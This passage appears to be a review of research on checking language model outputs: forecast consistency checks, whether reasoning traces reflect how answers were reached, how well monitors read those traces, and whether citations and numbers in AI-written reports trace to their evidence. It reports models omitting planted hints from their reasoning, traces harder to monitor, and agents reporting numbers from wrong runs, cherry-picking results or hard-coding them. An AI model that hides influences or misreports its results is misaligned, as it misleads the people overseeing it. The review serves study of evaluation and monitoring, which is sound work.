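Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tested a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest contradictions and varies them to find worse ones. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The gain was in the severe cases. In the first run, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the algorithm's positions, compared with 0.01% of the random ones. A low failure rate on random tests may therefore mean that the tester missed the kinds of positions where failures occur.

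Fluri and colleagues conclude that a system with such contradictions can't be trusted with high-stakes decisions. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Leela still plays better than any person who might replace it. The contradictions are more useful for finding positions that Leela misjudges.

The same team tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now obsolete. For 11% of the events they asked about, GPT-4 gave probabilities for the event and its opposite that added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical one with a worse record. Lawyers would agree that an extra felony should not help a suspect get bail, even if they disagreed about who should get it.

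### Turning contradictions into bets

These checks suit forecasts because the right answer may be years away. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by the profit someone could make from it. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.60 to an event happening and 0.55 to the event not happening. If these are the prices of two tickets, each of which pays 1 if its prediction comes true, a bettor who sells both collects 1.15. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor keeps 0.15 whatever happens.

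A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when the forecasts fit some probability distribution.

Paleka and colleagues used a version of this measure in which prices move as the bettor trades. For an event with probability $p$ and its opposite with probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

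$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

This measure gives about 0.023 for 0.60 and 0.55. Values of 0.01 or more counted as failures, and 0.50 and 0.60 give roughly 0.01. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also has a total that is 0.10 away from 1, but its value is about 0.057. The higher value makes sense because the system has in effect rated the same risk at both 1% and 11%, which call for different decisions.

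Paleka and colleagues then compared the forecasters' contradictions with their accuracy, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the check. It was strongest for the check on whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equalled the probability of both. The correlation between contradictions on this check and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the simple check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be somewhat more accurate. The researchers tested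 few forecasters, and they note that stronger models are probably both more accurate and more consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer link between consistency and accuracy in fifteen more recent models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events on the next trading day, such as the return falling in a certain range. They computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. For the pair 0.60 and 0.55, this profit would be 0.075, because the bettor stakes one unit on each ticket. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for the most consistent model to 0.199 for the least. Ranking the models by consistency gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But the models' accuracy differed little, and the difference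 was statistically clear for only 32 of the 105 pairs of models. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same answer on all five runs for 95% of the questions. Rerunning it would have made its forecasts look dependable, and only comparing its answers to different questions exposed the contradictions. These contradictions grew when Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%.

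When GPT-OSS-120B was asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. That suits someone who wants consistent forecasts, but a reviewer looking for errors should ask the questions separately. Simple checks may also be too easy for current models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers did very well on two such checks, one of which was whether they gave a lower probability to a higher bitcoin price threshold.

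### When a model judges its own work

Many automated systems have a model review its own work, such as a coding tool that checks its own changes for mistakes. This review is of little use if the model applies different standards when writing and judging. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models for this inconsistency on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. In one test, a model had to alter a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the altered question. If it chose another option, it had contradicted itself. In other tests, it gave an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid.

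On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had produced as valid and 0.67 when judging examples they had produced as invalid. Scores varied widely between models.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then looked at a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed more with their own output also repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.036) but based on only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

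The link between consistency and mistakes may arise because a model that approves whatever it has written will score as consistent and also miss its own errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate a habit of saying yes from a stable grasp of the concept. The link weakened a lot when they left out one test, in which the model wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasons and then judged it. The study doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it gives good reason not to choose a model for medical work on the basis of its consistency.

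### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is useless, but it never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues point out that it would also pass several of their other checks. A wider set of checks would expose it. For example, if A has a probability of 50%, and B given A also has 50%, then the probability of both should be 25%, but this forecaster says 50%.

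Adding more consistency checks will not catch every bad forecast. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities are consistent because they fully describe one possible world, so they would pass any consistency check.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, as coherentists hold. In *What Price Coherence?* (1994), Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected with the case of a detective who suspects a man named Dunnit of murder. Several credible witnesses reported seeing him do it, but another reported seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, which would explain the conflicting reports. Yet the fuller story contains an additional claim that might be false. If the original beliefs are all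 true with probability 0.6, and the twin exists with probability 0.9 given those beliefs, the whole story is true with probability 0.54. Adding a claim can never raise the probability that all the claims are true, even if it makes them fit together better.

Defenders of coherence reply that this leaves out where the claims came from. The fit between claims can be good evidence when they come from separate sources that are each somewhat reliable, as with the independent witnesses who tell the same story. In an invented example, one claim is that a pump in a factory has failed, and another is that a tank there is overheating. Each has a 50% chance of being true. Because one tends to cause the other, there is a 40% chance that both are true and a 40% chance that neither is. Two reports then arrive, one that the pump has failed and one that the tank is overheating.

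| Source of the two reports | Chance that both claims are true |
|---|---|
| Independent reports, each right 70% of the time | 72% |
| First report right 70% of the time, second always written to fit it | 56% |
| Two coin flips | 40% |

The reports are equally consistent with each other in every row. If they are independent, they make it much more likely that both claims are true. If they were produced by coin flips, that probability stays at 40%. A second report written to match the first adds no evidence beyond the first.

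Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved under slightly different assumptions that greater coherence does not always make independent, partly reliable reports more likely to be true. However coherence is measured, the more coherent of two equally reliable sets can be less likely to be true. The defence therefore holds in many cases but not all, and it requires reports that are independent and somewhat reliable to begin with.

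A single answer from a language model is closest to the middle row of the table. The model generates each sentence based on the earlier ones, so the sentences would tend to fit together even if the first one were false. Agreement within one long report is therefore weak evidence that the report is true. Answers from separate sessions are closer to independent reports, although they come from the same model and share its mistakes.

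### Training a system to pass

Developers who see that contradictions accompany errors may try to remove the contradictions. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple method, telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large contradictions between answers about an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. But contradictions between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not clearly improve.

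Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to make them consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the program used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. The researchers warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to score well on it without forecasting any better.

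In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use an election example to show that removing a contradiction can make one of the forecasts less accurate. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These cannot both be right, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it wrong. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone which case applies.

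They tried several ways to correct forecasts that GPT-5.1 made using web search. In one, they trained a small model to revise groups of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each forecast. The table shows the changes from the original forecasts.

| Repair | Brier score (lower is better) | Contradictions among probabilities that should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
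| Smallest numerical change that makes them consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Small model trained for accuracy and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, not trained for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| The same as the fourth row, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction and made its forecasts worse. Training the small model for consistency removed many more contradictions but did not measurably change its accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning, which let the small model compare the evidence behind conflicting forecasts. That gain was not clearly larger than the gain from averaging ten runs, since the difference could be due to chance.

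Consistency is still useful to someone who must act on several forecasts at once. But once developers have trained a system to pass a check, passing it becomes weaker evidence of accuracy. A team that uses contradictions to find errors should therefore keep some checks out of training. Paleka and colleagues also suggest using an adversary that keeps writing new checks the system is likely to fail. When one of these reveals a contradiction, the reviewer should look at the evidence behind both answers before changing either.

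## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A reviewer who wants to know how a model reached an answer can often start with the reasoning trace the model wrote before it. The trace usually reads like an account of that process. A trace is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and researchers have spent several years testing how faithful traces are.

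### A record and an argument

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model what share of a group own at least four televisions if 30% of the group own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its written reasoning, the model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24, and it chose 7.2%.

A reader can take this trace as a record that the model reached 7.2% by multiplying, or as an argument that 7.2% is right, which the reader can test by checking the multiplication. If the model had chosen 7.2% because the prompt contained a leaked answer key, the trace would be a false record, but the argument would still be valid.

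A faithful trace can also lead to a wrong answer. In one test, the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. Its written steps then led it to 6%, which was not among the options, and to a final choice of 4.67%.

If the argument is complete and the reviewer can check every step, the reviewer can judge the answer whether or not the trace is faithful. Faithfulness matters when the reviewer has to take part of the argument on trust, such as the claim that "the scan shows no mass". It also matters when people want to know how a decision was made, for example whether race played a part. Finally, it matters for predicting how the model will do on the next case, because a model that relied on an answer key will do worse without one.

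Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, they counted 16 of 42 papers that did so.

### Planting a hint

One way to test written reasoning is to influence a model's answer and check whether the reasoning includes that influence. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by biasing the prompt, for instance with worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. This shifted the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for them in their written reasoning.

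In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to write long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces in these cases openly relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of this variation.

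Young also scored the traces a second way, by searching them for keywords and sending those with no keywords to a panel of three models. The two methods often gave different results.

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it, by Claude Sonnet 4 | By keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
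| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from a key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods probably gave different results for the professor's opinion because they counted different things. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the professor and then gives other reasons for the answer could pass the first test and fail the second. Young did not compare either method with human judgements.

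DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed. The percentage therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Some answers may also have switched by chance, since each model answered each version of a question only once. In those cases the hint had no effect, so there was no influence for the trace to mention.

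*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper replaces each trace that fails the hint test with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the model was using the trace, even though the trace omitted the hint. This is a fair objection to calling such a trace a fiction, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know about the omitted influence.

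### Changing the trace

Lanham and colleagues had used the same idea in 2023. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace can't have produced it. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

First, the researchers cut each reasoning trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without a trace, whereas a trace raised its accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%.

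They then inserted mistakes, as in the television example, and found a similar pattern. When they replaced the trace with a row of dots, accuracy was no higher than with no trace, so the extra computing time could not explain the benefit of writing one. They also had a model paraphrase the traces. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the benefit came from the content, not the exact wording.

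A trace may be accurate even if the answer doesn't change, because the model may have reached the answer internally by the same steps it then wrote out. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe those internal steps. Traces that change answers also don't necessarily improve them. On a set of logic questions, traces changed the answer fairly often but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

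On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter model. This suggested that traces become less faithful as models grow. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the measurement on other families of models. After correcting for the models' preferences for particular options, it found that the measure correlated strongly with accuracy, which raised the question of whether the measure reflects faithfulness.

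*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using a puzzle in which every step has a known right answer. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D. The model reads a list of swaps and writes down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue.

Say the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2. The right arrangement is B, A, C, D, but the experimenter writes C, A, B, D. The next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. A model that uses the written step will answer C, A, D, B, while one that tracks the letters internally will answer B, A, D, C.

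The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16–18% of the time, and those with 14 billion followed it 97–100% of the time. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families also followed it more often than smaller ones. Part of this increase reflects ability, because a model that can't carry out swaps can't carry an error forward correctly. But the increase remained when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own earlier steps had been right.

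The difference in tasks may explain why these results look like the opposite of the 2023 finding. The large model in 2023 could answer many of the science questions without writing out its reasoning. In Xin's puzzle, no model did better than chance on four or more swaps unless it wrote down the steps. A larger model can do more without writing out steps, but when it needs to write them, it probably depends on them more closely than a smaller model does. Xin's evidence comes from one artificial task and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the largest systems.

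After the planted error, no model returned to the right arrangement in more than 6% of cases. On a task like this, a reviewer who finds one wrong step has good reason to reject the answer.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test whether they already encode the final answer while the trace still presents several options as open. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' internal activity at any point in the trace. They also interrupted the trace and made the model answer immediately. For comparison, they had another model read the trace up to the same point and report whether it had indicated an answer yet.

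On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, but the model reading the trace could only predict it much later. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, both began near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by comparing how fast the two accuracies rose as the trace went on. A gap of zero means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its traces lagged somewhat behind its internal activity. Stopping as soon as a probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, at similar accuracy.

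The researchers call the extra text "performative", which may suggest more pretence than their results establish. The probes show that the answer was available early, but not why the model kept writing. A mathematician who sees a solution before writing it out can also produce a good proof that does not record how they found it. Some of the apparent hesitation was also informative. The model backtracked or reconsidered almost exclusively in responses where the probes had registered a large shift between answers, although Boppana and colleagues could not consistently show that the backtracking and the shift happened at the same moment.

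### When the task requires the writing

Barez and colleagues conclude that traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". The hint tests show that a trace can read well and still misrepresent the computation behind the answer. On this view, a doctor or judge should have other evidence that a trace is accurate before accepting it as the explanation of a decision.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, accepts that readers can't take everything in a trace at face value. It asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. METR compares a trace to a scratchpad that a model uses to plan or keep track of earlier steps. A person's rough working may also leave out much of what they thought and still show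 where a calculation went wrong.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes traces that rationalise an answer from traces that carry out the computation. If a model can't do a task without writing out intermediate results, its answer has to depend on something in that text. Xin's puzzle and the hard questions in *Reasoning Theater* support this view.

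The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A trace can contain the intermediate results needed to solve a hard problem and still omit that a professor's supposed opinion changed the answer. Barez and colleagues are right that such a trace does not fully explain the answer, and METR is right that it may still be useful for finding errors. On either view, a trace that doesn't mention an influence gives a reviewer little reason to think there was none.

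A team can roughly test whether a model's traces record how it reached its answers or only argue for them. The test compares the model's accuracy with and without a trace, on questions that have known answers and resemble the team's own. If the model does as well without a trace, it probably doesn't rely on the written steps to reach its answers, and the team should read them only as arguments. If accuracy falls sharply, the steps are also worth checking as a record, though they may be incomplete.

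### What the reviewer gets to see

Most reviewers do not see what these researchers saw. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four tiers of access: the model's internal activity, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace (such as the summary some companies show instead), and the explanation in the final answer. Each step away from the internal activity can lose information. A summary may drop the hedging and false starts that would have warned a reader, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

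In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young measured how often information in the raw trace is missing from the final answer. He returned to the cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint (10,506 by a slightly different count) and searched both texts for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

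The keyword lists included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "source", which a long trace could contain without acknowledging any hint, so the true gap may be smaller. But a reviewer who reads only the explanation in the final answer can't assume that it includes everything in the trace.

Outsiders depend on developers to say how informative the traces are. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish on five points:

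- whether qualified outsiders can see raw traces and the relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the traces are
- how faithful they are
- how often a monitoring system misses harmful behaviour
- how much better monitors do with the trace than with the model's actions alone

All three companies fully disclosed only the last. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from different faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind does not systematically report such results in its safety reports. Outsiders can't easily compare the companies or repeat the measurements, because most of these results come from private evaluations.

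How easily traces can be monitored also varies from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the traces of its new model GPT-6 Astra were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was more challenging to monitor than past models, but that its traces were still legible and informative. Favourable results on older models are therefore weak evidence about the traces of a new one. Davies and Bearman recommend that independent evaluators with deeper access repeat the audit.

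### Seeing the reasoning and misjudging it

A reader with the full trace can still misjudge it. Li and colleagues therefore separate four properties that researchers often run together.

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an outsider read the reasoning? | Access to a trace |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the internal computation? | Tests on the model's internal activity |
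| Monitorability | Can a particular checker detect what it is looking for? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple rule |
| Localizability | Can researchers find a small part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Changes to that part that alter the behaviour predictably |

In the main case, a fairly small DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters analysed pieces of code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched the human labels 42% of the time on 59 new cases. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

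The task was hard for people too, but less so. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two human graders scored 0.56 with each other, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them. The jury was mostly too lenient, giving a better grade to 12 of the 16 analyses that people had labelled incorrect. When the researchers made it demand quoted evidence from the code, it became too strict and rated almost nothing correct.

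According to one analysis, certain characters hidden in a text would make a program set aside too little memory. The explanation was coherent, and all three models on the jury accepted it. But it was wrong, because the function that measured the text and the functions that copied it all stopped at the same character.

Li and colleagues also found modest evidence that the DeepSeek model's written reasoning was faithful to its internal activity. When they removed a pattern of activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. Whether the reasoning was faithful does not affect the finding that the jury failed, since comparing an analysis with a reference answer does not require knowing how the model produced the analysis.

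A successful check may likewise provide no evidence about whether the trace is faithful. In a second case, Li and colleagues planted an expert's supposed opinion in the prompt, and GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether that opinion had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. A rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the trace added nothing to what the answer already showed.

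Stronger models will probably make better juries than the ones in this study. Li and colleagues point out that once a jury may be better than the human graders, agreement with them no longer shows that the jury is right. The evidence must then come from another source, such as running the code to see whether the flaw is real.

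## Can each claim be traced to its evidence?

A reviewer who can't tell how a model reached its answer can still check the evidence the answer cites. A claim is *traceable* if a reader can follow it back to the passage, dataset or program run that supports it. The same report may contain both traceable and untraceable claims. A claim can be traceable without a faithful reasoning trace, because even if the model wrote it from memory and found a source afterwards, the source can still show that the claim is right.

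The link between a claim and its evidence can fail in four ways:

- The source does not exist. A report by the consulting firm Deloitte, for example, cited invented works.
- The source exists but does not support the claim. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, describe a Google answer to a parent whose child had bumped their head. It told her to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.
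- The number is real but comes from another run or condition. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found an AI-written paper that reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method. In the agent's files, that score belonged to a baseline run.
- The citation is correct but the method behind the evidence is unsound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount an evaluation by the research institute Epoch AI in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The results were real, but little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection.

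A reader can catch an invented source by looking for it and an irrelevant one by reading it. But they need access to the files to catch a number taken from the wrong run, and expertise to judge the method, however good the citations are.

### Splitting a paragraph into claims

A sentence often makes several claims, and its source may support only some of them. Checkers therefore usually split a text before they compare it with its sources. Take this paragraph from an invented report, which cites a 60-page evaluation of a bus trial:

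> The Riverton trial began in March 2024 and cut the average wait from 14 minutes to 9. Daily passengers rose by 20%. Most passengers preferred the new timetable, and the service cost less to run than the old one.

| Claim | What the evaluation contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial began in March 2024 | Page 3: a start date of 4 March 2024 | Supported |
| The average wait fell from 14 minutes to 9 | Page 17: from 14 to 9 in the rush hour, from 12 to 10 over the whole day | Contradicted |
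| Daily passengers rose by 20% | Page 22: from 5,000 to 6,000 | Supported |
| Most passengers preferred the new timetable | Nothing about preferences | Not found |
| The service cost less than the old one | Page 41: £410,000 a year, compared with £450,000 | Supported |

Without the table, the reader has to search 60 pages for five claims, and might stop at page 17 after seeing the numbers 14 and 9. The table lets the reader look at four short passages, do one division and correct the two waiting times. The claim about preferences takes longer to check, because no passage can show that something is missing from a document. The reader has to search the document for the claim, ask where it came from or delete it.

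Splitting the paragraph into claims also lost the causal meaning of "cut", which implies that the trial caused the shorter waits. The table only covers whether waits became shorter, so a reader should compare the list of claims with the original paragraph before relying on the list. A program can at least confirm that each quoted passage appears word for word in the source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in its evaluation method.

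Checkers also have to decide which sentences need evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) requires a citation for concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but exempts sentences that summarise claims already cited. The exemption saves work, but a summary can overstate the claims it summarises, and it may be the only part a busy reader sees.

Some claims are based on a dataset instead of a passage, so checking them takes a calculation. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser tool for checking an article against its data. The tool offered automatic verdicts, a chatbot, a table and a chart builder. Some participants started with the AI and others with the data, and they checked the AI's conclusions mainly with charts.

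### How often citations support the text

Researchers usually report citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentences, and citation recall, the share of sentences that have such support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how human assessors at the US standards institute NIST grade each sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. If an answer has one sentence with partial support, one with full support and one with no citation, its precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and its recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. A system can therefore have high precision simply because it cites little.

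In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and collected its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above the search results. They could compare 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them, and an automatic classifier rated 47% as supported. The classifier was stricter than human coders, accepting 54% of a sample of 100 statements when the coders accepted 67%. Correcting for this gave an estimate of 57% (confidence interval 45% to 69%). About a fifth of all the statements in the answers were factual claims with no citation.

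Longer research reports have similar problems. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But a language model used as a judge found that the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on which model wrote the report. People had reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions. A reader who opens a link and skims the page will therefore usually be reassured, whether or not the page supports the claim.

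When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The counting rule may explain some of the low scores. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so the earlier sentences would be marked unsupported if the citation backed only the last one.

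Other benchmarks give higher figures. On *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The studies use different questions and scoring rules, so these figures don't show that citations have got worse since. *InsightRAG* (2026), for example, counts partial support as support. The language model judges are also imperfect. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. Small differences between systems are therefore hard to interpret, but several of these studies found large shares of unsupported claims.

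Some of those claims had evidence that was lost while the report was being produced. A research system often has one model read web pages, another take notes and a third write the report. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each step of three open-source systems and compared them with the material that step had received. Steps that summarised a single document made errors in 1–15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a step that summarised several pages together made errors in 62%. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose when the main model assembled the report. Roughly a third of these were claims that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. A language model again judged the sentences, and its labels matched human ones on 76% of 50 sentences.

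Citations can also support an answer's statements without the answer being good. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the health answers against criteria written by physicians. They found practically no correlation (0.01) between the share of supported statements in an answer and its score for accuracy and completeness. Answers without any citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because Google's model writes largely from what it learned in training and adds citations afterwards, or because the cited pages are poor. Noise in the measure could also have hidden a modest link, since there were only about four checkable statements per answer and the classifier disagreed with people on 19 of 100. Even so, citations alone are not good evidence that the whole answer is accurate.

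### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

When an AI agent runs its own experiments, the evidence is in its files, which few readers open. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 resulting papers for research integrity. Of the judge's checks on whether the paper matched the code, 52% failed. One paper, for example, claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. The judge found signs of overt cheating, such as results written directly into the code, in only 1% of checks, so commentators' usual term for such failures, fabrication, seems inaccurate.

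To find out where unsupported numbers came from, two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They saw the text around each number and the three closest matches in the agent's files, and could look at other files too. Of the 256, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211:

- 158 were traceable to the result that the paper described
- 47 appeared in the files, but for a different experiment, measure or run
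- 6 did not appear as a result anywhere in the files

The sample overrepresented numbers that were likely to be traceable. Corrected for this, the study's figures imply that between two-thirds and three-quarters of all reported numbers could be traced, and that about 81% of the unsupported ones were real values in the wrong place. Some papers, for example, reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run as the average of three. The six missing numbers were not necessarily fabricated, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

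The obvious automatic test is to search the files for the number. This accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because almost all of them were somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. If $C$ is the set of words around the claim and $E$ the set of words that label a stored result, the score is

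$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Suppose the claim has nine words around it, the stored result has four, and three words appear in both. That makes ten different words in total, so the score is 3/(√10 × √9) ≈ 0.32, above the minimum of 0.12 for certification. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than all ten, because in a file full of similar results almost any number would match something.

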